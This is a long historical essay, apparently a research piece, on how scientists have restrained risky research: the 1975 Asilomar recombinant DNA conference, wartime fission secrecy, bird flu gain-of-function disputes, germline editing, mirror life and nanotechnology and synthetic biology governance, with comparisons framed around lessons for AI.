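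Eleven people signed, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The committee kept the list of experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), which studies the episode as a possible precedent for AI safety.

### Matching the experiment to the laboratory

The meeting ran from February 24 to 27, 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media.

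The biologists had almost no data on the danger. Philippe Kourilsky, a participant quoted in *Trust in Science*, said that nobody could find out whether the experiments were hazardous without doing some of them, and so taking some risk.

The way around this was graded containment. *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material* credits the idea to the biologist Sydney Brenner, one of the organizers, who had already recommended it to a British working party. Participants stopped asking whether recombinant DNA as a whole was safe. For each class of experiment they estimated how bad an escape might be, then chose precautions to match. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels and a class of experiments that nobody should do yet:

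| Risk | Some of the precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only | Putting frog DNA into bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | Putting monkey DNA into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to another antibiotic |
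| Too high for now | – | Copying toxin genes |

The biologists agreed that copying random fragments of monkey DNA needed a moderate-risk laboratory, but that frog DNA could be copied in a low-risk one. The DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, seemed more likely to contain dormant viruses that could infect people, and a biologist copying random fragments wouldn't know which ones contained a virus. If the biologist later purified a piece of monkey DNA, knew what it did and judged it harmless, work on that piece could move to a low-risk laboratory.

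Physical containment, such as gloves and air locks, keeps organisms inside the laboratory. The conference put even more emphasis on biological containment, which means using bacteria too weak to survive outside. Each could partly substitute for the other, so weaker bacteria might allow a simpler laboratory.

This arrangement let people agree on precautions while still disagreeing about the danger. Those who thought monkey DNA harmless and those who found it alarming could both accept gloves for a year or two, especially since the statement provided for regular reviews. The arrangement also eased Kourilsky's difficulty, because biologists could do the experiments behind barriers and learn from them. But the participants had agreed on a safety norm without a shared problem statement. They had no test for whether a particular organism was dangerous, and they admitted that the first estimates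 of risk would be "intuitive".

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that each experiment got a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological one from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Physical barriers still mattered at that level, because a liter of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, and around 10,000 of them would survive if someone poured it down the sink.

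### Why a doubtful meeting agreed

The organizers thought the participants would reject their draft, so they decided not to hold a vote and planned to present the draft as their own opinion. On the last morning Brenner asked for a vote anyway. One observer counted no more than five or six hands against any part of the draft.

The lawyers who spoke the night before seem to have made a large difference. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a place on the program, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. Berg recalled that some listeners "blanched", and that afterwards the participants could no longer go home without recommending anything.

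Many participants also feared that Congress would write the rules if they didn't. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Berg warning that others might impose standards if the recommendations looked self-serving. "We must start high and work down," he said. This fear helps explain why the first rules were so strict.

The people asking for restraint were also among the most eminent in the field. Berg, Brenner and their fellow organizer David Baltimore all went on to win Nobel Prizes, Baltimore that same year. The NIH could also enforce rules because it paid for most of the research in the United States. Its advisory committee adopted interim rules based on the Asilomar statement the day after the meeting ended, and the NIH made the 1976 guidelines a condition of funding.

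It is hard to say which of these influences mattered most, since they all pushed in the same direction. But scientists apparently kept to the moratorium even though the NIH didn't enforce it, so money can't be the whole explanation, at least for a halt of seven months.

A few prominent scientists dissented. Cohen recalled that he voted against letting the organizers write up a consensus afterwards and saw only two other hands raised, Watson's and that of the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, though Henry Bourne, who published the recollection, put a question mark after Lederberg's name. Cohen and Watson had signed the moratorium letter, and Berg had consulted Lederberg before giving up his own experiment. Watson now wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines, and complained that nobody could measure the risks.

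Cohen objected to the way the organizers ran the meeting. He thought people who disagreed were afraid to say so. If he was right, a show of hands in front of Berg and Baltimore would have overstated the agreement, and a secret ballot would have been much better evidence.

### Did it work?

Grace separates several questions that people tend to run together when they call Asilomar a success.

Scientists seem to have kept the moratorium. Grace relies mainly on Berg, who wrote that everyone observed it but was not a neutral witness. Nobody inspected laboratories. But the field was small enough for word of a serious breach to spread, and no account of one has surfaced.

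The guidelines have a more mixed record. Laboratories with NIH money had to follow them, and Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed as well, although the rules didn't bind companies. But academic laboratories, at least, didn't always obey. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, was racing to copy the rat insulin gene. He used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi writes that the laboratory learned of the mistake on February 4, kept working with the bacteria for a time, and then destroyed them. The published paper named a different carrier, which the NIH had certified only three weeks before the scientists finished, and some people suspected that they hadn't done the experiment as described. An observer in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

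The organizers had intended the rules to loosen as evidence came in, and they did. The NIH began relaxing them in late 1978. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some high schools taught them.

The hazards people feared in 1975 never appeared. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Accidents remain possible. The Harvard geneticist George Church told Grace about an engineered mousepox virus that was more dangerous to mice than the natural one, though its makers had expected it to be milder.

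The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. The designers usually deleted a gene that the bacterium needed to make some nutrient, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. But ordinary *E. coli* in sewers and intestines still make that nutrient, and the weakened bacteria can feed on what spills out when those cells break open. Church said that his group had repeated some of the early tests and found this happening. His account calls for some caution because he had developed a competing way to disable bacteria, but the mechanism is plausible.

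### Can a precaution against nothing succeed?

Berg defended Asilomar as a worthwhile precaution, even if the feared harm never occurred. He said the committee members privately thought there was little or no risk, but none of them could say it was zero.

The biologists had no figure for how likely their experiments were to cause harm. In September 1974 the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis wrote to Berg that foreign DNA was probably getting into gut bacteria all the time. He argued that if the resulting hybrids had any advantage over ordinary bacteria, they would already be everywhere. Biologists now know that microbes do take up foreign DNA constantly, so Davis was largely right. But in 1974 his argument was a plausible guess, and it gave little reassurance to laboratory workers, who Davis agreed might catch something. Given what biologists could have known then, a short halt to look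 into the risks seems reasonable.

The burden on researchers was fairly small. The moratorium itself lasted seven months, although Watson complained that the guidelines delayed some of his experiments by a couple of years. Laboratories also became safer in ordinary ways. Many biochemists had moved into the field without training in handling microbes, and some sucked up liquids by mouth or poured gallons of live culture down the drain. Berg and Church both count the improvement in these habits among Asilomar's main results.

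It is much harder to know whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half the harm, but if it would destroy civilization, they only delay that by about a month.

The scientists might also have found it hard to stop for longer. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but worried about everyone else's, and Pollack admitted that he would probably have done the same. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will accept a short, narrow halt and some extra expense, but very limited evidence about whether they would abandon a promising line of research for good.

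### What the meeting left out

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. He and Berg later said that keeping to technical questions was one reason the meeting succeeded. Critics thought this restriction was the meeting's main flaw. Inf'OGM (2025) quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who complained in 1975 that the meeting had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications.

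The dangers excluded from the meeting turned out to be more real than some of those it covered. After the Soviet Union collapsed, reports revealed that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA, in part to make microbes that resisted treatment. Berg defended the omission by saying that the participants had no control over germ warfare, and a resolution at Asilomar would hardly have stopped a secret military program. One of the working groups did call for a treaty against such weapons. Still, Church thinks deliberate misuse was what the participants should have worried about.

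The organizers mostly invited people who did the research or planned to. They considered Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist active in debates on the ethics of genetic engineering. When one of them asked him about risks, he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research, and they didn't invite him. Few experts on infectious disease attended, and Boyer recalled that the participants knew little about the subject. Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, told the audience that it wasn't competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was "a social decision".

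The most awkward criticism concerns money. Yi shows that Cohen reported the new technique to Stanford's patent office on June 24, 1974, a month before he and Boyer signed the letter asking others to hold back. Stanford applied for a patent that November, during the moratorium. Two scientists who had worked on the experiments objected to being left off the application. In February 1975, Stanford officials discussed how it would look to seek a patent while telling others to "go slow". Berg knew about the application but apparently feared that publicity would derail the talks on safety. At Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss the application when one of the two scientists asked about it.

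Cohen said that the university had started the patent process and that he wouldn't profit personally. The timing could also be explained by the legal deadline for filing, which was about to pass. But most people who voted at Asilomar didn't know that two leading figures in the moratorium were named as inventors in a patent application. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Genentech later used an artificial gene to make insulin, partly because the NIH's restrictions applied to natural DNA.

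### Cambridge decides for itself

Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's mayor, Al Vellucci, liked to fight with the university and suggested that its scientists might create a monster. On June 23, 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council held a hearing that ran until one in the morning. Two weeks later, the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of residents.

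The members included a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist. Over several months they toured laboratories at Harvard and MIT, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between Baltimore and the biologist George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. Cambridge then passed the country's first city law on recombinant DNA, which largely adopted the NIH guidelines.

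The board, made up mostly of laypeople, spent months on the question and reached a conclusion close to the scientists' own. Supporters of Asilomar can take this as a sign that its rules were reasonable, but the board may have had little else to work from, because scientists had already defined the options. Either way, residents had questioned the experts before accepting the rules, and a city law can bind laboratories that take no NIH money.

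Other cities began considering their own rules, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. Singer, who had testified in Cambridge for the NIH, opposed legislation in 1976. She later concluded that a federal law should cover all such research, whoever paid for it, partly to keep rules from varying from place to place. None of the bills passed. Berg thought that people lost interest in banning the research once it promised to make money.

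### Fifty years later

People still invoke Asilomar in arguments about gene editing, and AI researchers held their own meeting there in 2017. In February 2025, more than 300 people met at the site to mark the conference's 50th anniversary and discuss the future of biotechnology. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos, an organizer of the 2025 meeting, described three competing memories of the 1975 conference. Some people see it as a model of responsible self-governance, others see it as a needless interruption of good science, and a third group thinks an elite used it to escape regulation.

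Campos didn't choose between them, and there is some evidence for each. Scientists did hold back voluntarily, the danger was smaller than they feared, and one of their aims was to avoid legislation.

The organizers of the 2025 meeting tried to correct the omissions of the first. They invited social scientists, artists, policymakers and 60 younger researchers, and put biological weapons on the program. Yousif Shamoo, a biologist who worked on the topic, thought a clear condemnation of such weapons would be valuable. Abugu (2025) left convinced that biotechnology urgently needed to give ethics and equity a central place. Some participants were frustrated that the discussions hadn't gone further, though the biologist Joff Silberg called the meeting "the first leg of a relay race". GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) describes an open statement in which outside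 groups challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting.

In 1975 the participants voted on a single statement about one technique. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the anniversary meeting led to 27 "entreaties". Each needed the names of only 30 participants, about a tenth of those who attended, so an entreaty could be published without the agreement of the meeting as a whole.

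## When have scientists held back research, and when has restraint failed?

The biologists who stopped some of their experiments in 1974 expected to resume them within months. In four other cases, scientists tried to hold back research or its results for longer, or when they had more to lose. Physicists tried to keep their results on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, and virologists argued over experiments that made bird flu spread more easily. Geneticists agreed not to start pregnancies with edited embryos, a practice called germline editing because the child can pass the changes on. Most recently, biologists asked one another never to build "mirror life", cells made of mirror-image versions of the usual molecules.

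| Case | What people tried to withhold | Who could defect | What ended or secured the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–1940 | Results, but not experiments | Any well-equipped physics laboratory | A French team refused in 1939, but war and journal editors secured it in 1940 |
| Bird flu, from 2011 | Details of two papers, then the experiments | Laboratories with other sources of money | Researchers ended their own pause, and the US government later cut off funding |
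| Germline editing, from 2015 | Pregnancies, but not laboratory research | Any skilled biologist with a willing clinic | One scientist broke the norm in 2018, and China then made this a crime |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Creation of a living mirror cell | Nobody for about a decade | Nobody is known to have tried since the warning |

### Fission: one refusal was enough

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear bombs years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He had thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries (Weart 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and found the idea of secrecy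 alien.

After news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

By mid-March Szilard and Fermi both had evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi still thought that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Under Szilard's plan, scientists would still send papers to journals, so that the submission date protected their claims to their discoveries, but the journals would hold the papers back. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would see the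 manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr soon agreed to help.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. The team had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons, and it expected nuclear power stations long before bombs. Joliot disliked secrecy and feared that other teams would publish first. As far as he knew, the pact came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. Fermi had written to him two days after Szilard's first letter and had not mentioned secrecy. A mistaken American news release also gave the false impression that the important facts were already out. In April Joliot cabled that he would publish, and the Columbia physicists then released their own papers.

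Joliot's next paper estimated that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true number is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. According to Weart, the paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

### The second attempt at secrecy

War made physicists more willing to withhold results. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had allowed the Columbia papers to be published the year before, also asked him to withhold it, and Fermi reluctantly agreed.

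That June two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't connected their work with bombs, published a discovery that was a step toward making plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a small committee at the National Research Council, was already writing to journal editors to ask them to send him papers on fission before publication. Breit and his colleagues cleared the harmless papers and held back the rest, promising to publish them later with their original dates.

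Within a few weeks, Breit's plan covered all American fission research. The government had no part in it, and the government's uranium committee had earlier left censorship to the physicists. The plan was similar to Szilard's, but Breit could go to the journals, which authors couldn't easily avoid. He was also writing as France fell. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

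Weart suggests that withholding Fermi's carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded from his own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. German researchers turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it. If Fermi's figure had been published, Bothe would have had good reason to check his own.

The historian Mark Walker disputes how much this mattered. In 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, examined traces of boron and cadmium in carbon, impurities that absorb neutrons and could explain Bothe's result. In Walker's account, army officials understood that purer carbon might work but thought it too expensive to make. In 1942 they also decided against an industrial-scale effort to build a bomb. Secrecy may well have made German reactor research harder, but it probably wasn't why Germany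 had no bomb. It also hindered the Allies, because French physicists who had escaped to England, and the British who followed their lead, neglected carbon too.

Breit's committee hid American fission results by withholding papers, but the missing papers also made it more obvious that there was something to hide. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had published in 1940. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Aidinoff and Kaiser report in *We've Been Here Before* that Igor Kurchatov, who later led the project, and his colleagues also took the drop in publications as confirmation of their suspicions. The missing papers weren't the only clue, since Soviet spies had already reported on British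 bomb research in 1941.

### Bird flu: a finished experiment and two papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic naturally.

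That December a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two papers without their methods. Many virologists objected that health officials needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work so that people could discuss it.

The dispute over publication ended first. Nobody had a workable way to share the methods only with those who needed them, and a World Health Organization meeting in February favored publishing in full. After seeing revised versions, the American board reversed its position and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by June. The researchers extended their pause to about a year and then ended it themselves, although those with American funding had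 to wait for new rules before resuming.

Laboratory accidents led the US government to intervene again in 2014. A federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers elsewhere found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the government stopped funding gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities, on influenza and two other viruses, though it later exempted some projects. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause and added an extra review for risky grants, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

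### Why virologists couldn't agree on the risk

Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins published an estimate in 2014. They started from the record of American high-containment laboratories, where about 0.2% of laboratories had an accidental infection in a given year. They then took the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic as somewhere between 5% and 60%. For one laboratory working for one year, this gives

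0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, up to 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%

or between one chance in 10,000 and about one in 800.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory was far safer than average, with precautions such as extra barriers and staff vaccination. Taking these into account, he estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. His figure for the annual risk was at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

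No available evidence could decide between Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk and Fouchier's. A laboratory that has gone ten years without an infection could have a yearly risk of one in a hundred or one in a billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby's record covered laboratories with different precautions, and Fouchier had to estimate how much each of his precautions helped. None of them could test whether a virus that spreads among ferrets would also spread among people. A study commissioned by the NIH and published in 2016 mostly compared the risks of different experiments, because too little was known about human error to estimate absolute risks reliably.

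Virologists also disagreed about the benefits. Supporters said the experiments would show health officials which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Critics thought researchers could learn most of this more safely. Biologists could relax the Asilomar rules as they learned from cautious experiments. But years of flu experiments without an accident would do little to settle an argument about an event that might happen once in a thousand years.

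### From a pause to a funding ban

The argument became more political after Covid-19, which some people suspect began with a laboratory accident. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy on risky pathogen research. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to COGR, an association of research universities. On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the policy and, in the meantime, suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. An NIH notice that June, quoted by the University of Maine, ended funding for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspended it for the rest.

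The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, but the policy took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven broad ways, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent panel must review borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

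The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of these experiments, is pleased with the policy. He reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training, and not risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

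The ban also has a large gap, because it doesn't bind institutions that take no federal money. The government only strongly encourages them to follow the policy and warns them that ignoring it might affect future grants. It says closing this gap would take a new law.

One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish their own guidance, and another gives them 180. The shorter deadline passed in mid-November 2026. Late that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still listed the projects the NIH had flagged as being paused until the agency set its rules. Fifteen years after the ferret experiments, restraint in the United States depends on a funder's decision, and virologists still disagree about whether that restraint is wise.

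### Germline editing: what one scientist could do

In December 2015, scientists from several countries met in Washington to discuss human gene editing. In their closing statement, the organizers supported laboratory research, including on embryos. But they said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate.

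The statement didn't say how to tell when society had reached a consensus, or who would decide. In 2017 a report from the American national academies said that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight. Some readers took this as a relaxation of the norm, and the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui cited the report to support his own project.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already reliably prevent a father from passing it on. The editing therefore exposed the children to unknown risks for very little medical benefit.

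Several American scientists had known something of He's plans. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement and told He that he disapproved. Others said they had tried to talk him out of it. None of them warned the public or Chinese regulators. They evidently accepted the norm, but it didn't specify what to do or whom to contact when a colleague was about to break it.

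He Jiankui's university fired him afterwards, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. The court also found that he had forged ethical approval documents. China's guidelines had ruled out pregnancies with edited embryos but carried no real penalty, so in 2021 the country made implanting such embryos a specific crime. Meanwhile, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Asilomar organizer Paul Berg, had called for a global moratorium.

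Scientists have followed the norm better since then. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he isn't known to have gone ahead. He Jiankui's prosecution in China and official disapproval in Russia probably did more than the summit statement to discourage imitators, although the statement had helped establish that He Jiankui's work was misconduct.

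Private companies are again challenging the restraint on editing embryos to make babies. In 2025 two American startups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said they were working toward editing embryos to prevent disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it wouldn't try to start a pregnancy unless its research showed that doing so was safe. Congress has blocked American regulators from considering trials of edited embryos since 2015, but a company can look for a country that permits them. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. Many of their members edit patients' cells, which doesn't affect later generations, and they could lose public support if a baby from an embryo edited by another company fell ill.

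### Mirror life: a warning a decade early

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Proteins in known organisms use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the mirror-image versions, which may be useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them. The researchers couldn't rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species" (quoted in Boing Boing, *Here's a great new thing to worry about*, 2024). They asked scientists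 not to create such bacteria, which they estimated nobody could do for at least a decade.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of the scientists had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. They changed their minds while working on the 299-page technical report that accompanied the warning. Two of the scientists wrote for Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, everyone trying to create mirror bacteria had stopped. The team was well placed to know about work in academic laboratories but was unlikely to know about a secret program.

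Support spread quickly. In February 2025 the anniversary meeting at Asilomar produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it wouldn't pose severe risks. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a UNESCO bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists held more meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing. That July the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone from creating it, KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports.

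The American policy of July 2026 also bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, which a footnote includes in the definition of dangerous research. The policy came only 19 months after the warning in *Science*.

### Why did agreement come faster?

Timing probably explains much of why restraint succeeded or failed. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that scientists have the most influence over a technology early, before many people have invested their careers in it. Fermi and Joliot had results ready to print in 1939, and Fouchier had finished his experiments. The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria had yet to make them, though they might have done so in the 2030s, and they could continue most of their current work.

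But an early warning isn't enough. MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) recounts that chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, when another team made the first mirror-image protein. Some biologists still later set out to make mirror organisms. The 2024 group made a much more detailed case, and some of its members were giving up their own ambitions, which made the warning harder to dismiss as an outsider's complaint.

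Mirror-life researchers disagree more about work already under way. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could help produce useful drugs and enzymes, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Zhu acknowledges the hazards, including those of mirror molecules themselves, but also sees benefits such as enzymes that break down plastic. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the warning, thinks pursuing mirror life isn't worth the risk. Scientists find it easier to agree on a distant endpoint than on which of today's projects to stop, which is consistent with Korzekwa's argument.

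Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as the warning implied. A presentation published by the National Academies argued that a catastrophe was probably much less likely, partly because mirror bacteria would have to compete with ordinary ones, and that much more research was needed before anyone considered a moratorium. British government advisers have pointed out that mirror molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Researchers can't settle this by studying a mirror bacterium without first making one, which the warning opposes. But they can safely test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, so this disagreement should be easier to narrow than the one over flu.

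Others worry that the restraint is too weak. A response in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that agreed stopping points help legitimate researchers but do little to stop someone who wants to cause a disaster. The Biologist reports that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't imposed an immediate moratorium. Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

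Early restraint can also disappear quickly. For years, research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight was almost taboo among climate scientists. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published a paper taking the idea seriously, and Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years.

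## Which conditions made agreement succeed or fail?

The taboo on research into cooling the planet broke down within two years of one prominent paper, while aircraft manufacturers have followed written rules for their software since the 1980s. Several conditions might explain why some agreements last longer than others. A visible accident, the threat of regulation, a small field or eminent sponsors may help an agreement start. It may also matter whether the agreement has a measurable target, requirements that are easy to meet, a gatekeeper to check compliance, or members who suffer from one another's failures.

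### Earlier comparisons

The most systematic search for these conditions was Loke's summer research project, *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*. In 2021, Loke gathered 20 possible cases from web searches, the literature and colleagues, spent an hour or two on each, and scored how closely each resembled AI development. The final six were fission secrecy, Asilomar, biology journals' attempts to restrict dangerous papers, synthetic biology, DNA manufacturing and nanotechnology.

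Loke found five factors that seemed to help: a prominent risk, the threat of regulation, a small field, and support from gatekeepers and from well-known scientists. Loke calls the scores "highly subjective" and found it hard to tell how much each factor mattered. Four of the six cases come from biology. Loke also asks what makes self-governance efforts more likely to occur, but somebody made an effort in all six cases, so answering that question would require comparing them with fields where nobody tried.

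In *Self-Governance in Science*, the lawyer Stephen Maurer examines what gives private rules their force. He describes how American fire insurers in the late nineteenth century wrote detailed fire codes and hired inspectors because they couldn't otherwise tell which factories were careful.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for RAND. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI, so the selection favored well-known cases. The comparison suggests that agreement on norms has to be sustained, but Vermeer warns that none of the four is a perfect analogue. The research group AI Impacts has also studied precedents. Grace's study of Asilomar is much more detailed than Loke's two-hour study, but a single case can't show which of its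 features mattered.

### Two failures and a partial success

Nanotechnology deals with materials and devices measured in millionths of a millimeter. After a workshop in 1999, the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, drew up guidelines against self-copying machines that could survive in the wild. Nobody knew how to build one, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody ever would. Meanwhile, companies were selling products that contained tiny particles with uncertain effects on health. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked manufacturers to report voluntarily what they made. By the end of the year, 29 companies and trade groups had done so, and the agency estimated that nearly 90% of the nanomaterials on the market had not been reported.

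Loke links the failure to reach agreement in nanotechnology to the lack of a prominent danger. The nearest thing to an accident came in 2006, when about 100 Germans fell ill after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, which turned out to contain no nanoparticles. Using one word for two unrelated problems probably also made agreement harder.

Synthetic biologists, who design and build genetic material, came closer to agreement. More than 300 people met at Berkeley in May 2006. Keasling and Endy, in *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity and Biosafety*, promised them a chance to "debate, vote and launch community initiatives". Just before the meeting, 38 outside organizations called on the scientists to abandon self-governance and hold a public debate, according to ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006). The participants then decided against a code of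 conduct meant to prevent bioweapons, as New Scientist's *Synthetic biologists reject controversial guidelines* (2006) reported. (Maurer had drafted the proposal, so he isn't a detached observer of self-governance.)

Loke attributes this failure to a lack of gatekeepers. BioEdge's *Engineers of Synthetic Life Search for Guidelines* instead says that the scientists yielded to public pressure and put off the decision. If so, outside pressure hindered agreement, whereas at Asilomar the fear of outside rules helped people agree. The critics in 2006 objected to scientists writing the rules at all, so a code meant to reassure them would have annoyed them.

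The meeting did produce a draft declaration on companies that make DNA to order. It asked them to check each ordered sequence for dangerous genes and each customer for legitimacy, and encouraged scientists to avoid companies that didn't. OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006) cites a survey in which only five of twelve companies checked their orders systematically.

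In June 2006 the *Guardian* revealed that its reporters had bought part of the smallpox genome by mail. Leading DNA synthesis companies then formed consortia and wrote screening rules. Oye (2012), in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks*, argues that without this story the industry would have had no motive to act. That seems too strong, since some companies already screened orders, but the story probably led the others to act sooner.

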